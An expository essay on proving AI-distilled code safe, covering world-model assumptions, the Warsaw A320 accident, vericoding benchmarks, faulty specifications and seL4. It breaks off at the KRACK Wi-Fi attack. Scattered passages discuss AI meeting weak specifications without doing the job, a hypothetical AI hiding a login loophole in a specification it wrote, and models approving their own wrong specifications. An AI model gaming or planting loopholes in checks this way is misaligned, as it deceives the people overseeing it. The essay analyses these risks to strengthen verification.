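# Specifying real-world safety for verified code distilled from AI models

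## What a proof about code shows and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a formal specification, a statement in a logical language of what the program must or must not do. The field took shape in the 1980s, and by 2000 chip makers and developers of critical software routinely used its tools. Its advantage over testing is that a proof covers every input, not just the ones someone thought to try.

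Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, are hard to verify by proof. A network is a very large collection of numbers, adjusted during training until its outputs are right. Nobody wrote the procedure it carries out, and usually nobody can read it. Some researchers therefore propose training a network on a task, extracting what it has learned into ordinary program code (distilled code), proving that the code meets a formal specification, and running the code instead of the network. Many critics of this plan accept proof as a method but object that a property like "causes no harm" is difficult to state formally, so the hard work moves into writing the specification and describing the world it relies on.

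### From trained network to checked code

The best-known version of the plan comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They want powerful AI systems to run only as proof-carrying code, software that arrives with a formal proof of its own compliance, on hardware that refuses anything else. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis, for modest guarantees such as type safety (a program never treats a piece of text as a number, for instance). The newer plan stretches the idea a long way, on the expectation that AI will find proofs too complex for people to write. It has four steps:

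1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge the task needs.
2. Write the specification that the code must satisfy.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

Machine learning already beats human programmers at step 1 for many tasks, such as translation, but it leaves the knowledge locked inside a network. For step 3, Tegmark and Omohundro see two routes. A language model can write the code directly, or a second AI with full access to the trained network can work out what the network does and rewrite that as a program, using a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability. One reason not to verify the network itself is that the insides of language models look too messy for proof. Another is that networks owe their power to how they learn, which no longer matters after training.

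The plan is strongest at step 4. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because a proof is a string of symbols and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. Splitting the proof into parts makes the search much smaller. Two separate searches over strings of 20 binary symbols involve about two million candidates, while one search over strings of 40 involves about a trillion. Checking a proof is easy by comparison. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express essentially all of mainstream mathematics. The checker is only 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to read. An AI may therefore write the code and the proof, but never the checker. The AI then doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the checker will reject a false proof no matter how clever the AI is.

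In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called steps 3 and 4 the really hard ones. Experiments in vericoding (having an AI write a program together with its proof) have found that AI systems have since become far better at both, so more now depends on step 2. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans do that step, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing, but they say little about how people would do it. They set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" in favour of better-defined ones: secure computers, blockchains, private communication and critical infrastructure. They write that it is "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

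It is easy, but it may not be quite what the owner wants, because a thief with a stolen password holds valid credentials. The same paper has a better example, meant as a complaint about lax security. For 15 years, the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that no missile could launch without the code would have been sound throughout that time.

An early distillation experiment avoided this kind of trouble by using tasks with obvious right answers, such as "the sum of the last two numbers", so there was no need to debate what the code ought to do. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a memory forward, on 62 small tasks such as adding two binary numbers or keeping a running total. For each task their method, MIPS, searched for the smallest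 network that got every test item right, simplified its weights, and then examined its memory states. In the adding network these fell into four tight clusters, which the method interpreted as two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Turning the states into bits or whole numbers reduced the network to a lookup table. MIPS then looked for the simplest formula that reproduced the table and put it in a Python loop. It produced correct programs for 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, could not solve from examples. It failed where networks stored information in continuous quantities, as they did when finding the most frequent number in a list. The networks were tiny, and the researchers, Tegmark among them, called the work a "modest first attempt".

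### Program, specification, world, requirement

The adding program is small enough to show what a proof consists of. At each position it takes one digit from each number, *s* and *t*, and the carry *c* from the position before. It writes down a digit *a*, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and passes on a new carry *c′*, which is 1 if at least two of them are. In every case

*s* + *t* + *c* = *a* + 2*c′*.

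Suppose that after *i* positions the number written so far, plus 2^*i* times the carry, equals the sum of the parts of the two inputs already read. The equation guarantees that this also holds after position *i* + 1. It holds at the start, when everything is zero, so it holds at every length. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to show that their adder is correct for all binary numbers, not only those in the test set.

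Even here the specification takes some care. The Python program as printed runs for exactly ten positions and discards the last carry, so 1023 + 1 comes out as 0. That is wrong if the specification is "the sum of the two numbers" but right if it is "the sum, modulo 1024". Which one the user had in mind can't be determined mathematically.

A proof rules out a specification–implementation gap, in which the code does something other than what the specification states. There can still be a world–specification gap, in which what the specification and its assumptions state differs from what people need in reality. Work in an older branch of software engineering explains why a proof doesn't help with this second gap.

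In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson were trying to apply formal methods to requirements, the conditions that people want a system to bring about. Zave recalls that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they had worked out what requirements, specifications and knowledge about the system's surroundings were. They published their answer in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and Gunter, Gunter and colleagues condensed it in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000).

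The framework starts by separating the machine, which the engineers will build, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. A requirement R is about the environment alone. "No aircraft collide" is a requirement, and it mentions no computer. A specification S covers only what happens where the machine and the environment meet, such as which signals come in and which commands go out. The program P is the code. Between S and R there is a distance to cover, and what covers it is W, a set of statements about how the environment behaves. In its fuller mathematical form W is what AI researchers call a world model, a description of how the surroundings behave and respond to the system. Safety then needs two claims:

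- P satisfies S.
- W and S together imply R.

Verifying the code establishes that P satisfies S, provided that the computer runs the code as its makers promise. If somebody has written W and R in a logical language, a proof checker can confirm the implication as well. But W is a premise of that proof, so the checker confirms only "if W, then R", which stays true even when W is false. Only measurement, experiment and experience can support W, and none of them is a step in a proof. For example, one task in the MIPS benchmark, called "Newton's law of gravity", updates three numbers by subtracting 1 from the input to get a force, adding the force to the velocity, and adding the velocity to the position. One can prove that a program will always follow this rule, but the claim that a real stone follows it belongs to W, and that claim is false for a stone in air.

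A W whose statements contradict each other can do more damage than one that is merely false, because every R follows logically from a contradiction, and the checker will accept a proof of any of them.

There is also a limit to how much of W can be formalised. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, distinguishes definitions, which explain a formal term using other terms, from designations, which explain in ordinary language what a basic term refers to in the environment. Since each definition relies on other terms, some terms can only be explained by designations. An engineer can define "on the ground" as "switches 1 and 2 are closed", but must explain informally which physical switches these are and what has to happen to an aeroplane before they close, and must inspect the aeroplane to check that explanation.

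### The landing at Warsaw in 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The braking logic used no AI, and no programming error contributed to the accident.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the braking system and gives a second-by-second account of the landing. An A320 stops using ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift), thrust reversers (which turn the engines' thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. Fully deploying the spoilers or reversers in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft's computers allowed it only on evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, and the pilots could not override this restriction.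 The reversers required the shock absorbers on both main landing legs to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers required either that compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both main legs.

Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind, and the crew came in about 20 knots fast, as the airline's manual allowed. A weather front crossing the airfield gave them a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10, while the tower, working from delayed data, was still reporting a light wind from another direction. The pilot banked slightly to the right against the crosswind. At 15:33:48 the right wheels touched, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The crew, who believed that both landing-gear legs were on the ground, tried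 the brakes and pulled the reverser levers, but neither responded. The left shock absorber did not compress until 15:33:57, after the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, the wheel brakes took hold about four seconds later, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The commission estimated that it needed about 310 metres more to stop.

In the terms of the scheme, and taking the reversers alone:

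- R: when the aircraft is rolling along the runway and the pilots select reverse thrust, they get it; in the air they do not.
- S: the reversers deploy if the pilots select them and both main shock absorbers are compressed, and otherwise stay shut.
- W: both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is rolling along the runway, and never in the air.
- P: the program that runs the braking logic.

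W and S do imply R, but W was false for nine seconds. The devices responded when their conditions came true, so there is no sign that P departed from S, and a proof that P satisfies S could have succeeded.

Speed, a soft touchdown and the aircraft's bank kept the shock absorbers from compressing. The wet runway did not cause this, but it weakened the braking that followed. The tyres, three of them badly worn, rode up on a film of water, and deceleration dropped by about 30 per cent over the last 180 metres. Better sensors would not have reduced the delay. Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably valid sensors" among the research problems their plan needs to solve, but the switches at Warsaw would have met that standard because they reported the state of the shock absorbers correctly. Compression was a proxy, a measurable condition standing in for one that is harder to define, and on this landing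 the two did not match. The right definition of that harder condition is not obvious. An aircraft with one leg on the runway and its wings still lifting is partly landed, and somebody has to decide whether R covers it.

The braking logic was also only part of what went wrong. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, above all continuing the landing when they could still have gone around. It said the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual affected those decisions. It still asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

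Formal notation was useful here even without a proof. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* rewrote the flight crew manual's description of the braking system in a formal notation, which helped expose ambiguities and omissions in the text. The accident report has a similar problem. In one passage the investigators tie the wheel brakes to a wheel speed of 72 knots, and in another they state that this condition does not apply to the brakes. Writing the rule in logic would have forced them to choose. But no notation can reveal that 6,300 kg is too much load to expect on a shock absorber in a fast, banked landing, because that can only be learned by looking at landings.

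### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds turns this into a general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks a stated property, and likes formal verification as one method among several. The objection is to larger claims for it, in particular the three-part design of the Guaranteed Safe AI programme, in which a verifier proves a system safe relative to a world model and a safety specification. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. Hatfield-Dodds also does not expect explicit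 software, such as distilled code, to outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people would still run the network for some tasks.

Advocates answer that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs are at least written down. A threat model also has a W, but different people hold different parts of it in their heads. An AI company that tests a model and then releases it assumes that the world will resemble the tests. Tegmark and Omohundro ask those who favour other approaches to explain in detail how they guarantee success.

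The Warsaw accident gives this reply some support. The 6,300 kg figure and the 20 extra knots in the airline's manual were both definite numbers. An engineer who compared them, and remembered that pilots bank into a crosswind, could have found the conflict at a desk. Apparently nobody did in time, so writing an assumption down is not enough, though an unstated assumption is even harder to catch. One accident cannot settle the remaining dispute, which is whether putting W into logic finds more errors than the same effort spent on an informal list of threats.

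The reply is weaker where the advocates claim a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find, and that if it has a proof, no AI can violate it, however intelligent. But the axioms include W, so a proof rules out every violation that is compatible with W as written, but not one that begins with W being false. The opponent Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind is an intelligent adversary, which, unlike the weather at Warsaw, would search for weak assumptions.

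The best technical answer to this is to make W deliberately cautious. A sound over-approximation is a model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If the model does include them all, anything an engineer proves about it also holds for the real system, even though the model is inaccurate. In the A320's case, the engineers might have assumed only that each shock absorber compresses at some moment within ten seconds of the first wheel's touching down. With that W, an attempt to prove that the pilots promptly get reverse thrust fails, and the counterexample is a landing much like the one at Warsaw.

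If the engineers assume too little, for instance by allowing that a shock absorber may never compress, no useful design will pass. The ten-second bound is also a claim about real landings, so they still need evidence for it, although a loose bound is easier to support than an exact prediction. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this difficulty in discussing hardware. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key challenge is to bound the errors in the approximation and turn them into practical limits on behaviour.

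How hard that is depends on what W has to contain. For the adding program, it contains almost nothing beyond a working computer. For an aircraft, it contains masses, speeds, winds and pilots, most of which engineers can measure. The paper also proposes a DNA synthesis machine that may run only with a proof that its product is safe for humans. For that machine, W would have to contain much of human biology.

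## AI-written programs with proofs: the vericoding experiments

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over writing programs and proofs. Researchers have since run vericoding experiments to measure how often AI succeeds when given the specification. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk presenting the distillation plan, Tegmark cites success rates of 27% in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. He also says that the success rate for the easier task of proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

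### The 2025 benchmark

These figures come from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, that Tegmark helped to build. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications. Some came from earlier verification benchmarks and were already formal. Others began as programming exercises or documentation for mathematical software such as NumPy, and an AI turned the plain-language text into logic. An AI also translated specifications between the three languages so that the same problem could appear in all of them. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

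One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits, the same job as the distilled adder. The specification requires the output to contain only 0s and 1s and its value to equal the sum of the two input values. The value of a list is its first digit plus twice the value of the rest. A program that drops the last carry therefore fails, which settles the question that the distilled adder left open. But a program may still add any number of zeros to the end of its output, because they don't change the value.

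The AI received each specification with gaps where the program and proof should go. A script searched its answer for known tricks, such as the Lean keyword *sorry*, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The language's checker then ran on the completed file. If the checker rejected the file, the AI got the error messages and tried again, for up to five attempts (ten on a hard set about big-number arithmetic). An answer that passed both the script and the checker counted as a success.

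| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |
| Dafny, proof only | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96% |

Most of the percentages in Tegmark's talk are from the right-hand column, which pools the successes of all the models tested. The 68% is instead the 2024 score of a single model, Claude 3 Opus, on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with their proof hints removed. The rise between single models is from 68% to 89%, which is still fast.

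Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for most of the proving, while Lean users write more of the proof themselves. Bursuc and colleagues suspect Lean scores were low because models had trained on Lean mostly for mathematics. Rust programs also need proofs about machine-level details, such as whether numbers fit in the memory set aside for them.

Bursuc and colleagues left 4,006 Lean tasks out of the 27% figure because those tasks had weaker specifications that allowed more trivial solutions. Of these tasks, 41.8% were solved by at least one model, so a high score can be a sign of bad specifications. Adding a plain-language description to the specification made no significant difference, so the models could work without being told what the program was for.

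### Scores in 2026

A year later, the Lean figure was badly out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) re-ran 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out sets whose specifications came largely from plain language or informal code. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these tasks in 2025, and GPT-5.4, used in much the same way, solved 24.6%. When GPT-5.4 could reason before answering, keep a record of its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of theorems, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices, or 15 cents a task, and the fifty-call run used about twice as much text.

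Feedback from the checker seems to account for much of this. *Eureka* (2026) compares systems on the 189 Lean tasks of *VERINA* (2025). General-purpose models proved between 10.6% and 19.6% of the tasks with 128 separate attempts at each. Every agent system that revised its work using Lean's error messages proved at least 84.7%. The search tool helps with a different problem. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), a comparison of the three languages, models writing Lean often cited theorems that do not exist.

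Individual proofs from real software projects have also become easy for AI models. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 96 of 100 such tasks on a low-effort setting, and all 100 with extra tooling.

Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 multi-module projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove every specification. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. Most of the specifications it didn't prove described properties of a whole system. Proving these requires a shared set of intermediate results, which the agents often failed to build. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so current agents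 could probably finish more than 27 projects.

### Meeting a specification without doing the job

Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order.

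The obvious fixes also leave gaps. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it, and the input is 3, 1, 1.

| Condition added | An output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number in the input occurs in it | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each number occurs equally often in both | 1, 1, 3 |

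The last condition, that count(*v*, output) = count(*v*, input) for every value *v*, makes the output a permutation of the input. It implies the three conditions before it, so it is enough to require that the output be in order and a permutation of the input. These two requirements allow only one output for each input, because the smallest number must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

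Even this specification sets no limit on running time. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it found one in order, which for 20 different numbers could mean more than two quintillion arrangements. Ye and colleagues saw a mild form of this in five cases, where an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The specification also allows two people of the same age to come out in either order when a list of people is sorted by age, which the owner may or may not mind.

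Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it, because GPT-4 had written only the "only if" half of the correct condition, "*x* is in the result if and only if it is in both lists".

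An incomplete specification like this one rules out some wrong programs but not all. A vacuous specification rules out none, for example because it constrains the output only for inputs that can never occur. Other specifications are complete and precise but describe something the user didn't want. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and others 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed, so a program proved correct for one reading would still be wrong for a user who meant the other.

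People usually notice when a specification is so strict that it rejects correct programs, because the AI gets stuck. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because it makes the proof easier and the checker still reports success.

### How often specifications are wrong

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. They noted that the models had still solved valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended".

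The most thorough audit so far found far more faults, in specifications written by people. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 programming problems, each with a plain-language description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer AI agents, the best of which completed 59, and then examined the failures. It concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

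In 48 of the 80, the error was in translating the idea into Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, the writer might mean "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest member" but write "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest member", which is impossible to satisfy when the list is empty. In another 21, the writer had misread the description.

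Trying to write and prove programs exposed only about half of the faulty references. The agents produced programs with valid proofs against many of the rest, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 34.

AI-written specifications do well on problems this simple. With some guidance, Claude wrote specifications that counted as acceptable readings of the description for 157 of the 161 problems, though that count relies heavily on the agent's own judgement. Results are weaker on harder problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants can attack each other's programs with awkward inputs. It used these attacks and the official tests to check whether each AI-written specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every check on 77.8% of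 the problems. The two other leading models did so on 51.1% and 57.8%, and open-source models on about a quarter or less.

The models could often solve problems they had failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and asked it for an ordinary Python program instead, and it solved 153 of them. Writing a correct program doesn't require stating what makes an answer correct, as a specification must.

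Contest problems come with careful descriptions. *FVSpec* (2026) instead started from 7,413 tests that working engineers had written for ordinary Python software. Its AI pipeline turned 2,623 of them into Lean problems, with a median score of 0.65 for structural faithfulness to the original.

Automatically produced fault rates may be unreliable. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined 469 cases in which AI-written specifications for VERINA problems had not passed an automatic evaluation. In 357 cases, the testing software itself had reported errors, and in the other 112 there was too little evidence to blame the specification. The CLEVER audit is more reliable because the people who built the benchmark checked each finding.

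### Ways to catch the faults

Testing a specification takes little work and needs no program. Lahiri proposes taking an input with its correct output, checking that the specification accepts the pair, then altering the output and checking that the specification rejects it. For sorting 3, 1, 2, the specification "the output is in order" correctly accepts 1, 2, 3 but also accepts 1, 2, even though the 3 is missing. Both checks are necessary. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which scores specifications this way, gives a vacuous one full marks for accepting correct outputs and zero for rejecting wrong ones.

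*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vericoding system that includes this kind of test and generates the altered outputs at random. One draft specification, for a program that reports whether a list is a rotated version of a sorted list, required only that the list have this property if the program answers "true". The random tests showed that the specification also accepted "false" for the list 1, 2, 3, so a program that always answered "false" would have passed.

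The same method found faults in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER. In CLEVER it found 18 faulty problems, while Sosso and colleagues found 80, so random testing misses many faults. Better tests catch more. In the Codeforces experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate would have been 77% if Agarwal and colleagues had checked only that its specifications accepted what they should. They also checked that the specifications rejected what they should, which lowered the rate to 58%.

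All of this assumes that somebody knows the correct outputs. Lahiri points out that only the user can say what they are, and recommends asking the user about cases where plausible programs disagree. TiCoder has an AI write several candidate programs, then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. Asked for the elements shared by two lists, it might show the user 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 and ask whether the answer should be 2, 2. By answering no, the user establishes that repeats don't count, without having to read any logic. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, used short benchmark functions, and depended on people recognising a right answer, which is easy for a list of numbers.

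Another approach is to compare specifications. If two AI systems formalise the same description separately and the results are not equivalent, at least one is wrong or the description is ambiguous. Such comparisons exposed most of the faults in CLEVER. The final list contains 81 faulty entries, of which 80 are references and one is a supporting definition. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, whose verdicts were not used to compile the list, independently attributed the fault to the reference in 76 and 62 of these entries respectively.

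In 13 more problems, however, the reference specification and the AI's were both defensible, and no proof can determine which one the user meant. The equivalence test can also mislead. It requires a proof that any program meeting one specification meets the other, which is trivially true if no program can meet either. Claude proved two equivalences that were trivial in this way.

Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that several specifications contradict one another. This exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The method catches only specifications that require too much, because one that requires too little is still consistent. To recognize that kind of error, one must know what the specification was meant to ensure.

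AI translation has gone furthest where the specification language is narrow. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a small language for describing data formats. A verified compiler then produces the code that reads the data. 3DGen has handled 20 standard network formats. The small language leaves fewer ways to go wrong than general logic does, and the agents start from long, detailed standards documents, which few safety requirements have.

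### Trusting the AI that writes the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that the AI needn't be trustworthy depends on a checker that rejects false proofs. If the AI also writes the specification, the checker gives incomplete protection. An AI could write a login specification that requires a password for every account but one, then produce a valid proof that the code meets it. In the talk, Tegmark avoids this problem by having a human write the specification. CLEVER shows how much can go wrong even then, so the realistic choice is between ways of checking a specification, whoever wrote it.

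Advocates can reply that there is now less to check. In Vero, GPT-5.5's runs typically ended with about 65 lines of program and over 1,000 lines of proof. Nobody has to read the proof, but a person does have to read the specification and every definition it uses. Those definitions can also contain faults. One CLEVER problem passed the equivalence test because both specifications relied on the same faulty definition. Britain's research agency ARIA funds auditing tools intended to make this reading easier.

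Other AI systems can help review specifications, but an AI is a poor judge of its own. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to review 191 of its own specifications that tests had shown to be wrong, and it approved 49 of them. The CLEVER audit suggests that using different models is better, although models trained on similar text may miss the same errors. The faults in these experiments were also unintentional. A loophole that a capable AI had hidden on purpose could be much harder to find, and the success rates above don't measure this.

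### Why theorems are easier

Mathematics shows how far AI can get once people agree on what needs proving. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. The next month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

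Hardly anybody could audit either proof by reading it, but the checker verifies the proofs, so people only have to audit the statements. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean this takes a line or two, using terms from a shared library with over 210,000 theorems. If the library defined powers wrongly, many of those theorems would fail. The classification's statement is harder to audit because it has to define every group on a long list, but specialists can compare each definition with the literature.

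A theorem also needs no world model. Its definitions fix exactly what its terms mean, so once the statement is right and the proof passes, there is nothing left to measure. A requirement such as "no aircraft collide" is just as short, but somebody has to decide how close counts as a collision and what to assume about winds, instruments and other pilots. The assumption that a pilot will respond to a warning within five seconds, for example, can't be proved from any library of theorems.

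## Verified software in use: seL4, Wi-Fi encryption and secure messaging

Of all real systems, a program that interacts only with other software is most like a theorem. Engineers can read the programs around it, and the processor has a published manual, so the world model W can be fairly precise. Formal verification has had its best results with such programs. One example is the seL4 microkernel, which Tegmark and Omohundro say people verified with "gargantuan effort".

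### The seL4 microkernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what each program may use. A microkernel does little else, and leaves jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of verified C code. A program running on it can use a block of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that specifies an object and its permitted uses.

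In 2009, researchers finished the central proof, functional correctness, which shows that the C code does what seL4's specification describes and nothing else. Later proofs show that under a kernel meeting this specification, one program can't change another's data, learn from it or interfere with its use of the machine without authorisation. For example, if program A's only link to program B is a capability to send it messages, A can change nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and the record of what B is currently doing. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

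Each proof holds for particular processors and settings, and extending them is slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, did not finish the proof about leaks between programs for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026. The theorems also have conditions of use. Until June 2026, the theorem about leaks held only if developers fixed, before the system started, how much processor time each group of programs would get for as long as the system ran. Many real systems need more time to start up than to run normally, so this condition made the theorem hard to use. Proofcraft then changed both the kernel and the proof to allow a switch between schedules.

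seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the rest of what engineers must take on trust. The main items are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm), which handle the hardware directly, are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
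- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak.

The seL4 team writes of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." One program can learn about another by timing operations, and the model doesn't include timing. The theorem still holds, but only for the channels in the model, so engineers have to deal with the others in other ways.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The project also points to CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used six years of processor time to test the version under development with random programs and never found it producing wrong code, though they found such errors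 in every other compiler they tested.

Software without proofs has fared much worse. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an AI pipeline that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a user with limited rights gain greater control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million. Linux has thousands of times as much code as seL4 and does far more, so the two are not directly comparable. But the result suggests what an AI attacker could find in the software that most computers run.

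### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this technology against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, professional hackers working for DARPA took over the original version in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

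The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Engineers, most of them from Boeing, divided the mission computer's software into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart. They left the camera software running on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws, but put it in its own compartment. They also rewrote the critical parts in safer languages.

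For a small quadcopter with the same layout, the engineers set four requirements:

- Only correctly authenticated commands from the ground reach the flight computer.
- Cryptographic keys do not leak.
- The flight computer receives no other messages.
- Untrusted software, such as the camera's, cannot influence the flight.

One component checks that each command is authentic, and it is the only route from the radio to the flight computer. If that component works and the compartments stay isolated, the layout ensures that the requirements are met, whatever the camera software does.

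DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the hackers had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera compartment, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight with people on board. According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the attackers had the source code and had taken part in design meetings.

DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera compartment is a little too strong. The engineers had proofs about the kernel and about how their tools set up the compartments, but they argued only informally from those theorems to the security of the whole computer. The proof for the program that sets up the compartments covered a precise model of the program, but not yet its code. The hackers were therefore testing the parts that no theorem covered, and the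 exercise was partly meant to uncover assumptions the engineers had missed. The result is good evidence for proof combined with hostile testing, though six weeks of human work is a weaker test than the Linux pipeline would be.

The requirements also left out some threats. The engineers assumed that the cryptography was unbreakable and did not try to prevent radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a drone to fail. One of the properties Fisher lists is that the vehicle acts on the authenticated messages it receives, so a drone that obeyed an authenticated command to fly into a hillside would meet all four requirements.

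### The 2017 flaw in Wi-Fi encryption

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it and the router agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the four-way handshake. In 2005, Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that affected nearly every Wi-Fi device and let somebody within radio range read traffic the encryption was supposed to protect.

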